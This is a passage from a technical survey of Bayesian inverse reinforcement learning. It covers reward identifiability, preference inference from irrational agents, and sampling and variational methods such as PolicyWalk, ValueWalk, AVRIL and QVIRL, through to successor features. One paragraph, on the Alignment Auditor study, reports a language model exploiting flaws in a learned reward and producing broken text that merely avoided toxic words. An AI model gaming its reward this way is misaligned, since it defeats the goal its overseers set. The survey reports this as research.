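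A single expert can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the task ends after a fixed number of steps. Over T steps, potential shaping changes the return by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on where the agent finishes. Shaping would therefore change the behavior of an expert who can finish anywhere, unless Φ were the same in every state. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study maximum entropy experts in deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. They prove that, if the task is long enough, the demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the lengths of the possible loops have no common factor above 1. A state where the agent can stay put guarantees this, since it creates a loop of length 1. They suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to learn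 what a mouse values should build a maze that lets the mouse stand still.

These theorems assume unlimited data and a known planning horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) examines the case where the learner has to guess the discount factors. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of guesses gave a reward that reproduced both policies and was unique up to a constant. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks, so uniqueness does not guarantee that the learner has found the right reward.

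### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can report the whole set of rewards consistent with the behaviour instead of choosing one or assigning probabilities. Researchers call this the feasible reward set. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) motivates it by noting that finding one feasible reward is trivial, since the zero reward is always feasible. Ng and Russell gave an explicit formula for the set in 2000. For an expert who always picks a₁ at the fork, the set is the half-plane w₁ ≥ w₂.

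The original definition requires an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces this requirement with a declared limit on how much return each demonstrator loses. Suppose an expert at the fork picks a₁ in 80 per cent of episodes and loses at most 1 unit of return on average. If s₁ is the better state, the loss is 0.2 × 9(w₁ − w₂), so w₁ can exceed w₂ by at most 0.56. If s₂ is better, the loss is 0.8 × 9(w₂ − w₁), so w₂ can exceed w₁ by at most 0.14. Each further demonstrator adds a similar constraint, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy them all.

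The researchers tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that could shorten the route. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal. With a single demonstrator, the truly optimal policy's return under the learned reward was 0.389 below the best possible, and with all 20 the gap fell to 0.043. For a maximum entropy learner, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers trained a language model to score answers. It scored the correct answer above a slightly flawed one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the maximum entropy version.

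The method has drawbacks that a posterior avoids. Someone has to supply the limits on lost return, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. The set also doesn't show which rewards are more plausible. It still contains the constant reward, so the researchers need another rule to pick a useful member. They choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be poor.

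The grid test also shows how a noise model can fail. The demonstrators passed the same useful portals every time without using them, and a learner that models all mistakes as random treats this consistency as a preference.

### Preferences or irrationality?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

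Suppose a person always takes a₁ at the fork. A competent planner with the weights (1, 0) would do this, but so would a planner that always picks the worst action with the weights (−1, 0). A planner that takes a₁ out of habit would also do it, whatever the weights. In general, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour given that reward, since a planner may ignore the reward and output the observed policy.

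Watching the person in more environments cannot show whether they maximise r or minimise −r, because both planners behave identically in every environment. By contrast, changing the dynamics or the discount factor removes many of the ambiguities due to potential shaping. The learner's potential loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy a learner adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss, and the learner cannot exclude that reward function if behaviour rules out none.

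Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the competent planner. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain a policy can be combined to generate it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as a planner that ignores rewards or a short-sighted planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account to be longer, because it needs additional information to separate the person's values from their biases. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so a person's values cannot be distinguished from their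 exact opposite by simplicity.

The argument in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is partly informal. It relies on program length, which depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The paper argues that its conclusion holds for any reasonable language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Whatever the language, a learner must average over planners to compute the probability of behaviour given a reward, and this requires a prior over planners. Bayesian IRL usually puts all of that prior on the Boltzmann expert, which excludes people who act from habit or seek the worst outcome before the learner sees any demonstrations.

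### Which errors are tolerable?

Every practical learner must make such an assumption, and people rarely match it exactly. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses the consequences mathematically. A short argument shows which errors in the assumption do little damage.

Suppose the learner assumes a Boltzmann expert, has unlimited data and allows any reward r(s,a). It can then reproduce any observed policy that gives every action some probability. To match the observed frequencies, its Q-values must rank the actions in each state from most to least frequent, so the policy it computes takes the expert's most frequent action. If that action is always the best one, the learner acts optimally, however unrealistic its noise model is. For example, the expert may have a different β or choose at random a fifth of the time. The inferred rewards will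 be the wrong size, but this does not affect the learner's policy in the same environment.

If the expert's most frequent action is a mistake, the learner copies it and infers that the expert likes the result. Simple features or a strong prior may prevent this by ruling out the odd reward needed to explain the mistake. They can also cause errors, because the learner may then fail to fit an expert whose noise is merely unusual.

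A wrong discount factor does more damage when the task changes. Suppose an expert with γ = 0.5 chooses between an immediate treat worth 2 and a₁, which leads to s₁ and 1 unit of reward per step there. The discounted value of a₁ is only 1, so the expert usually takes the treat. A learner given the treat's value but run with γ = 0.9 fits the same choices by setting 9w₁ = 1, which makes a step in s₁ worth only 0.11. If the choice is later between one immediate step in s₁ and a treat worth 0.5, the learner recommends the treat, although the step is worth twice as much to the expert.

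### Demonstrators who are teaching

A person who knows that a learner is watching may act differently from one who is only doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook who makes a point of washing their hands after touching raw chicken, so that a novice notices. In the paper's model, the teacher works out the posterior probability p that an observer would give the true reward after seeing each possible trajectory, then chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to p^α. A larger α means the teacher more strongly favors trajectories that reveal the true reward.

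To test the model, researchers had 60 people recruited online move around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others, the teachers, for helping a partner identify it. For two of the goals, teachers took the route that best distinguished their goal from the others on an average of 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the people who were only doing the task. In a second experiment, teachers showed which coloured tiles were safe by taking detours across them and even walking in loops, which would waste time if their only aim were to finish.

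A standard IRL algorithm that assumed ordinary behaviour still learned the rewards better from the teachers, because in the model the teachers choose trajectories with such an observer in mind. But the mismatch can still distort the strength of the inferred preferences. In the earlier fork example, with the two candidates (1, 0) and (0, 1) and β = 0.2, an ordinary expert with the weights (1, 0) picks a₁ with probability 0.858, but a teacher with α = 3 picks it with probability 0.9955. A learner that mistakes the teacher for an ordinary expert, and is free to estimate the weights, will conclude that w₁ − w₂ is 3 instead of 1. It gets the direction of the preference right but would give up too much elsewhere to reach s₁.

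### Better models and other evidence

One remedy is to give Bayesian IRL a more realistic model of how people plan. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model people who plan with familiar routines instead of comparing every possible sequence of actions. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and a taxi without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. If this person takes the taxi, a learner that assumes ordinary Boltzmann choices may wrongly infer that they enjoy taxi rides.

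Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver who sometimes reached a landmark by first driving to a familiar place next to it. The driver could enter up to five cells of the grid without penalty, and the learner had to identify those cells, choosing among about 6.7 million possible rewards. A learner that modelled the driver's routines remained accurate where standard Bayesian IRL failed. The new model also did much better than the standard one at predicting the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players navigate between Wikipedia articles by following links. The advantage persisted with only a weak prior over the routines. However, the method takes a lot of computation, because the number of ways to divide a trajectory into routines can grow exponentially.

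Such a model corrects only the biases that its designers thought of. An expert who acts on information hidden from the learner, for instance, can still look irrational. A more ambitious approach is to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work that does this by assuming either that people are close to noisily rational or that the learner can first train on tasks where it knows the reward. In the second case, the learner can observe the person's mistakes directly, but it must then assume that the person makes the same kinds of mistakes when the reward is unknown. Neither approach contradicts the impossibility argument, since each supplies information about the planner that behaviour alone does not contain.

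Asking an expert to compare options can resolve some ambiguities that demonstrations leave open. At the fork, someone could ask the expert whether an extra step in s₁ is better than nothing. An expert who enjoys being there would say yes, while one who only wanted to arrive would be indifferent. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length identify the reward of every possible transition, including its scale if the learner knows β. Comparisons between complete trajectories from the starting states cannot rule out some forms of potential shaping. These results assume unlimited data and mistakes that follow the softmax exactly. Without noise, comparisons reveal only the order of the options, not how far apart they are. A learner that can choose its own questions or test environments may also resolve ambiguities with less data.

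Stating a preference is also behaviour, so the learner still needs an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want. That assumption may be easier to defend than one about every action in a long task. A driver who misses a turn can say it was a mistake, whereas the demonstration alone might suggest that they prefer the longer road. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, and take this as a sign that humans share assumptions about planning and values. They propose building these assumptions into the learner explicitly, since it cannot derive them from what it observes.

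## How is the distribution computed, and how accurate are the approximations?

A program could compute the posterior for the fork by brute force. If each of the two weights has 21 possible values, there are 441 candidate rewards, and the program can calculate the likelihood of every one. With a separate reward for each of 16 states, the same 21 values give more than 10²¹ candidates, too many to check one by one. Practical methods therefore sample from the posterior, search for its peak or fit a simpler distribution to it.

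Testing each candidate also takes a lot of computation. The Boltzmann likelihood depends on Q*, so the program first has to solve the Bellman equation for the candidate reward, which is the whole planning problem of ordinary reinforcement learning. In large problems this means training a neural network to estimate the Q-values. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this training can take hours and that a sampler would have to repeat it thousands of times.

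### PolicyWalk

PolicyWalk, the algorithm that Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It takes a random walk through the possible rewards, with rules that make the time spent near each reward proportional to its posterior probability. The walk moves on a grid with spacing δ:

1. Start at a random reward r and find its optimal policy π by policy iteration, which alternates between calculating a policy's values and improving the policy.
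2. Pick a neighbouring grid point r′ at random.
3. Calculate the Q-values of the old policy π under r′.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π picks, π is no longer optimal. Run policy iteration again, starting from π.
5. Move to r′ with probability min(1, P(r′|D)/P(r|D)), or otherwise stay at r. Then return to step 2.

The last step uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so P(D) cancels and the program never has to calculate it. Averaging the visited rewards estimates the posterior mean.

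Reusing the policy avoids most of the planning, because a small step in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged. When the policy changes, the new one tends to be close to the old one, so a few rounds of policy iteration are enough. For a fixed policy π, the values are a linear function of the rewards, V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, where P_π holds the transition probabilities under π. Successor features use the same linearity.

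At the fork, the optimal policy changes only when the walk crosses the line w₁ = w₂. Suppose the expert has picked a₁ three times and a₂ once, β is 0.2, the prior is uniform and the grid spacing is 0.5. The likelihood is 0.104 at (0.5, 0) and 0.090 at (1, 0). The program accepts a proposed move from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0) with probability 0.86. It always accepts the reverse move.

The early samples depend on where the walk began, so it matters how quickly that influence fades. Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior and N states, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps. The theorem requires the largest allowed reward, Rmax, to shrink in proportion to 1/N, because the bound behind the proof contains the factor exp(4βN·Rmax/(1 − γ)). If Rmax stays at 1, with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, this factor exceeds 10³⁴ for only 10 states. A bound that large gives no useful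 guarantee, though it doesn't prove that the sampler is slow.

Shrinking the rewards to meet the condition changes the likelihood, which depends on βQ*. Ramachandran and Amir consider the condition harmless because multiplying the mean reward by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but if β stays fixed, the smaller rewards make every candidate expert nearly random. For example, if the weights at the fork must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and β is 0.2, no candidate expert picks a₁ more than 59 per cent of the time. Raising β to compensate restores both the original likelihood and the enormous factor. The proof also treats the number of recorded steps as at most N, and it uses the 2007 likelihood without the normaliser.

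### Searching for the peak

A learner that needs only the most probable reward can test far fewer candidates. Choi and Kim start from some reward, calculate the direction in which the posterior rises fastest, and take a small step that way. This requires the derivative of Q* with respect to the reward, which they prove exists almost everywhere. The exceptions are rewards at which the optimal policy changes. At the fork, V*(s₀) is 9w₁ on one side of the line w₁ = w₂ and 9w₂ on the other, so it has a kink at the line.

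Each step needs an optimal policy and a matrix inversion. The program stores both, together with a set of linear inequalities that describe every reward for which that policy is optimal. If a later reward satisfies the inequalities, the program reuses the stored results. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster on a grid of 576 cells. The MCMC sampler took much longer to converge on the same grid, and the gap grew when Choi and Kim increased the number of weights from 36 to 144.

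They also simulated a car race with 3,150 states and five features. The expert had a weight of 1 on reaching the goal and 0.1 on driving fast. The expert needed 20.4 steps on average to finish, compared with 24.8 for the policy from the MAP estimate and 33.0 for the policy from the posterior mean. Both methods estimated the weight on speed at about 0.3, so the learners' cars spent longer than necessary driving fast around the track. With a second expert, who preferred to drive slowly, both methods recovered the right policy.

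The search can stop at a local peak or anywhere along a ridge. For example, after three choices of a₁ and one of a₂ at the fork, with a uniform prior, all pairs of weights with w₁ − w₂ = 0.61 are equally probable and form a ridge. Where the search ends on this ridge depends on where it started.

### Estimating the likelihood from other tasks

Sometimes the learner has records of experts whose rewards it already knows. In medicine, for example, doctors' notes may state the goals of earlier treatments. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use such records to estimate the likelihood without calculating any Q-values. If step j in the records comes from an expert with known weights wⱼ, their estimate for new weights w is

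P(s,a|w) ≈ Σ K(s,a; sⱼ,aⱼ) K′(w; wⱼ) / Σ K′(w; wⱼ)

Both sums run over the recorded steps. The kernels K and K′ are bell-shaped functions that are largest when their two arguments are close together. The formula therefore measures how often experts with similar weights took similar actions in similar states. A standard sampler can then sample from the posterior without any planning.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the posterior concentrates on rewards that explain the behaviour as well as the true one does. The theorem gives no convergence rate. It also requires the known rewards to cover the space of possible rewards, but their experiments used only two to four. Suppose the records at the fork come from two experts with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), who picked a₁ 86 and 14 per cent of the time respectively. A candidate (3, 0) lies nearer to the first expert, so with narrow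 kernels its estimated probability of a₁ is about 0.86, whereas the Boltzmann model with β = 0.2 gives 0.995.

Kernel estimates also get worse as the number of unknowns grows. On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 separate rewards, the posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the corner but was wrong in some other states. For a simulation of sepsis treatment, the researchers instead used a few features, compressing 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three. With fewer than 1,000 recorded steps from the new task, the inferred rewards led to policies that lost either less value than those from a competing method, AVRIL, or about the same amount.

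### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues removed the planning problem from MCMC by reversing the order of calculation. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out which reward would produce them:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

This is the Bellman equation rearranged. Solving it for Q* takes many iterations because Q* appears on both sides, but computing the reward from known Q-values takes one step. The program uses the Q-values to calculate the likelihood and the reward to calculate the prior. If the reward depends only on the state, as at the fork, the program proposes state values instead of Q-values. For example, a value of 10 for s₁ gives w₁ = 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1.

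The prior is defined over rewards, but the walk moves through values, so the prior needs a correction. At the fork, changing the value of s₁ by 1 changes w₁ by only 0.1. In general, the correction is the determinant of I − γP̄, where P̄ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state–action pair to the next. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the correction made little difference in practice.

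The new order also makes the gradient of the posterior easy to calculate. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which follows the gradient to propose distant but still probable points. To separate the benefit of HMC from that of the new order, the researchers also tested PolicyWalk with HMC. They measured the seconds needed per effective sample, where the effective number of samples is lower when successive samples are similar.

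| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with values instead of rewards made sampling another 24 times faster. On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors, as they should.

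In the nine-state grid, the expert walked around an obstacle to a final square with a reward of 10. The posterior for that square included mildly negative rewards as well as positive ones, because an expert would also head there if every other square were worse. The rewards of different squares were sometimes strongly correlated, and several of the distributions were skewed.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that represents the Q-function. On three standard control tasks, it reached expert-level performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. Training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

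### Fitting a distribution with AVRIL

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The program chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts a member q of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior. It does this by maximising

E_q[ln P(D|r)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term is the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations over rewards drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The likelihood depends on Q*, so a direct implementation would have to solve the planning problem for every reward it draws.

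Chan and van der Schaar avoid this in their method, AVRIL, by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward in each state, and the other gives a single set of Q-values. For each recorded step from (s,a) to (s′,a′), the objective is

ln P(a|s,Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ ln q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))

The first term alone would be behavioural cloning. The third term links the networks by favouring Q-values whose implied reward, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), is probable under q. The coefficient λ sets the strength of this link. AVRIL needs no planning, no model of the environment and no interaction with it, which suits medicine, where a program can't experiment on patients.

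Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on daily records of intensive-care patients. It predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than five other methods. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell, which makes medical sense. But nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so this test can't be used to check whether the variances are right.

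The spread of q may not accurately reflect uncertainty about the reward. A single set of Q-values implies a single reward, so the spread depends mostly on how loosely λ links the two networks. For example, if the prior is standard normal and a step's implied reward is zero, the objective is largest when q has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − λ. Observing the same step a hundred times multiplies every term for that step by a hundred, which leaves this variance unchanged, whereas a true posterior would usually narrow.

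In a later nine-state test with known transition probabilities, Bajgar and colleagues found that raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 shrank almost all the variances to nearly zero, while lowering it to 0.1 produced essentially the prior. The exact values of λ at which these effects appear depend on how many terms of each kind the objective contains. The 2021 paper gives no rule for choosing λ.

### QVIRL: a distribution over Q-values

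QVIRL, which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2026, combines ValueWalk's reversed calculation with AVRIL's speed. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values, so it represents uncertainty about both the reward and the expert's best action. The learner can use this uncertainty to plan cautiously or choose useful queries.

For each state–action pair, a neural network outputs the Q-value's mean μ and standard deviation σ, along with a learned embedding, which is a short list of numbers. The covariance of two Q-values is σσ′k, where the correlation k is close to 1 if their embeddings are close together.

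The covariances matter because Q-values tend to rise and fall together. In s₁ at the fork, the reward is Q − 0.9Q, or 0.1Q, so if Q has a standard deviation of 10, the reward has a standard deviation of 1. Treating the current and future values as independent would give 13.5 instead. Demonstrations also provide information about the differences between actions' Q-values but not their common level, and only a distribution with correlations can be narrow for the differences and wide for the common level.

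To get from Q-values to rewards, QVIRL needs the distribution of V*(s′), the largest Q-value in the next state. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian. Bajgar and colleagues use an approximation that Clark published in 1961. For two variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, it starts from the exact mean of the maximum:

E[max] = μ₁F(ν) + μ₂F(−ν) + ωf(ν)

Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the variables, ν is (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω, and F and f are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. A similar formula gives the variance. Clark's method then treats the maximum as a Gaussian with this mean and variance, takes the maximum of that Gaussian and the third variable in the same way, and repeats this step until it has included every action.

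For example, if two independent Q-values both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. A simpler approximation uses the Q-value of the action with the highest mean, which would give a mean of 0 here. This underestimates the next state's value and so overestimates the current reward. It still worked well in most tests, and the researchers recommend it as a first version to implement. With either approximation, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, and its mean and variance can be calculated directly.

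The likelihood needs a second approximation, because there is no exact formula for the average of a softmax over uncertain Q-values. QVIRL uses

P(a|s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′)/√(1 + 3β²v/π²))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ and v is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. Uncertainty pulls the probabilities closer together. If the means at the fork are 9 and 0 and β is 0.2, the probability of a₁ is 0.858 when the learner is certain of them and 0.77 when their difference has a standard deviation of 10. The formula agreed reasonably well with an estimate from 10,000 random samples, though less well when the Q-values were weakly correlated.

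Training minimises

−Σ ln P(a|s) + KL(q ‖ prior)

where the sum runs over the demonstrations and q is the distribution over rewards implied by the Q-values. This differs slightly from the standard variational objective, which averages the log-likelihood, because QVIRL takes the logarithm of an average probability. That logarithm is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so QVIRL penalises a wide distribution less.

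With a finite set of states, the program can calculate the KL term over all of them. In continuous spaces it uses batches of transitions, ideally including some that the expert never made, because the network learns nothing about regions without data. Bayes' rule then no longer fixes the balance between the two terms, so the designer still has to set a weight, even though QVIRL avoids AVRIL's link between two networks.

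### Accuracy in gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. In each one, an expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as a reference for the true posterior. They gave AVRIL the transition probabilities, which the original version does not use, and chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to the reference on ten other grids.

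| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density of the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward distribution | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
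| Return of the learner's policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

A method is calibrated if its 90 per cent intervals contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. QVIRL meets this standard almost exactly, while AVRIL's intervals miss nearly half of the true rewards. A learner that planned with AVRIL's mean reward did worse than one that acted at random. However, QVIRL's predictions of the expert's actions were only a little closer than AVRIL's to those of ValueWalk, the reference method.

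Good coverage was fairly easy to achieve in this test because the researchers drew the true rewards from the same Gaussian distribution that the learner used as its prior, with a mean of −1 and a spread of 3. A program that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have had about 90 per cent coverage. The demonstrations included at most 25 of the 64 states, so for many rewards the correct posterior is close to the prior. If the 3 is a standard deviation, the prior alone would have a log density of about −2.52, not far below QVIRL's −2.44. The learner's return of 70.8 is better evidence that QVIRL learned something useful from the demonstrations.

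The simulated expert also followed the Boltzmann formula with the β that the learner assumed, so the test measures error from QVIRL's approximations and not from a wrong model of the expert. In a separate experiment with mismatched values of β, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. With few demonstrations, a deliberate underestimate worked best.

### From gridworlds to Atari

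Larger problems have sources of error that the gridworlds don't. The network has to generalise to states it has never seen, and the program usually estimates the value of the next state from a single observed transition, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic. The Gaussian shape may also fit badly, since several of the true reward distributions were skewed even in a nine-state grid. ValueWalk is too slow to provide a reference posterior here, so researchers have to judge the distribution by the policies and predictions it leads to.

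QVIRL was the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. Bajgar and colleagues trained it on 20 demonstrations from each of two Atari games and compared it with IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns a single Q-function. QVIRL scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, against 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn. Both differences are within the variation between runs. Behavioural cloning scored 19.1 and 597, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders.

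These scores show that a learner can keep a distribution over rewards and still play about as well as one that doesn't, but they don't show that the distribution is accurate. The researchers also measured the log-likelihood of expert actions in held-out demonstrations. QVIRL scored −2.09 in Pong and −5.19 in Space Invaders, much better than IQ-Learn's −12.43 and −8.99. Part of this advantage comes from how the methods were scored, since only QVIRL's probabilities allowed for uncertainty about the Q-values.

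Both games have six actions, so a uniform guess would have a log-likelihood of −1.79 per action. If the reported figures are averages per action, as in the Lunar Lander test, QVIRL predicted the expert's actions worse than a uniform guess would. It must then have given high probability to many wrong actions, despite its good calibration in the gridworlds.

### Language models

Two papers apply AVRIL's objective to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it to infer the reward, which it treats as a hidden cause of the example text. *X-KD* (2026) uses it for knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model. Both depend on AVRIL's link between one Q-function and a distribution over rewards, so the gridworld results are a reason to check their variances before relying on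 them.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tries to find out what a trained model has learned to pursue. It avoids the planning problem by treating the prompt as the state and the whole reply as a single action, after which the episode ends, so the Q-value is the reward. The reward is w·φ, where φ is a summary of the reply taken from a language model's internal representation, and the paper fits a Gaussian distribution without covariances to w.

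Each demonstration is a pair of replies to the same prompt, one from the original model and one from an "expert" model that the researchers trained to avoid toxic language, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. The likelihood assumes that the expert's reply usually has the higher reward, and the probability depends on the difference between the two rewards through a softmax. The models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters.

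The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text, and more clearly for the larger of two models. The average rewards of the two groups differed by 1.3 standard deviations for the model with 1 billion parameters and by 1.8 for the one with 8 billion. In a second test, on helpfulness, the reward was higher for the expert's reply about 73 per cent of the time for both sizes, and its calibration did not improve with size.

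Bou and colleagues also divided the pairs into five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The distribution narrowed steadily and ended far narrower than one they fitted in a single round. They interpret this as reduced ambiguity about the reward. But exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so if both versions used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation rather than from evidence.

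The uncertainty in the reward was also almost perfectly correlated (0.989) with how far a reply lay from the training data. The researchers take this to mean the method can flag unfamiliar inputs. But much of the correlation follows from the model's form. With a linear reward and a Gaussian distribution over w, the variance grows with the square of the features, so replies with extreme features always look uncertain.

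In the most informative test, the researchers used the inferred reward to train the original model again. With the posterior mean from the second round or later, toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward, which came from a classifier. With the mean from the first round, the model exploited flaws in the reward and produced repetitive, broken text that avoided toxic words. The researchers could not check whether the intervals around w contained the true values, as Bajgar and colleagues did in gridworlds, because the classifier has no corresponding weights.

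## What do successor features change in the inference?

The Boltzmann likelihood depends on Q*, so a program normally has to plan again for every candidate reward. Successor features split a Q-value into two parts. For a given policy, the vector ψ (psi) describes what the agent will encounter and does not depend on the reward, while the weight vector w represents the reward. Once ψ is known, a dot product gives that policy's Q-values under any candidate reward. The savings are limited because the expert's policy, and therefore ψ, also changes with the reward.

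### From future states to future features

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that a learning program should represent two states similarly if similar states follow them. Dayan's successor representation is a table M, in which M(s,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of s is

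V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. At the fork, an agent that takes a₁ spends one step in s₀ and then stays in s₁ forever. Its row of M for s₀ is therefore 1 for s₀, 9 for s₁ and 0 for s₂, which gives a value of 9w₁. In matrix form M is (I − γP_π)⁻¹, the same matrix that PolicyWalk uses to turn rewards into values.

The table needs a column for every state, which is impossible when states are continuous. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced visits to states with totals of features. If the reward is w·φ, the Q-value of a policy π is

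Q(s,a) = E[w·φ₀ + γw·φ₁ + γ²w·φ₂ + …] = w·E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …] = w·ψ(s,a)

Here φₜ is the feature vector at time t, and the expectation is over what may happen after the agent takes a in s and then follows π. The weights are constant, so we can take them outside the expectation. The remaining expectation is ψ(s,a), the vector of successor features.

Successor features obey their own Bellman equation:

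ψ(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) π(a′|s′) ψ(s′,a′)

The sum runs over next states and next actions. The equation is the same as the one for the Q-values of a fixed policy, with features in place of rewards, so any method that estimates those Q-values can also estimate ψ. For example, after each step the program can move its estimate of ψ(s,a) slightly towards φ(s,a) + γψ(s′,a′).

In s₁ at the fork, the equation is ψ = (1,0) + 0.9ψ, so ψ is (10,0). One step earlier, ψ(s₀,a₁) is 0.9 × (10,0) = (9,0), and by the same reasoning ψ(s₀,a₂) is (0,9). The dot products with w are 9w₁ and 9w₂, as before. If the weights change to (2,5), the program gets the new Q-values, 18 and 45, without solving the Bellman equation again. Some texts, such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), start counting features from the next state, which makes the two vectors (10,0) and (0,10). The reward definition has to follow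 the same convention.

*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) estimates ψ from recorded transitions alone. It fits a matrix F that predicts the next features from the current ones, then sets ψ to (I − γF)⁻¹φ. This works only if the current features predict the next ones linearly. They don't at the fork, because φ is (0,0) in s₀ whichever action the agent takes. The formula would therefore give ψ(s₀,a₁) = (0,0). Adding a feature for each action in s₀, with a reward weight of zero, would fix this.

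Barreto and colleagues developed successor features for agents that receive rewards, but they note that inverse RL had already represented values in a similar way. For instance, the discounted features in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm are a policy's successor features, averaged over starting states.

Separating ψ from w also shows what a learner must recompute after a change. If the two roads at the fork swap ends, ψ(s₀,a₁) becomes (0,9), but the weights stay the same. If only the preferences change, the old ψ still evaluates the old policy correctly. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use this property to adapt an agent when the cost of entering parts of a map changes, updating a small set of weights instead of retraining the whole network.

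### Reusing policies for a new reward

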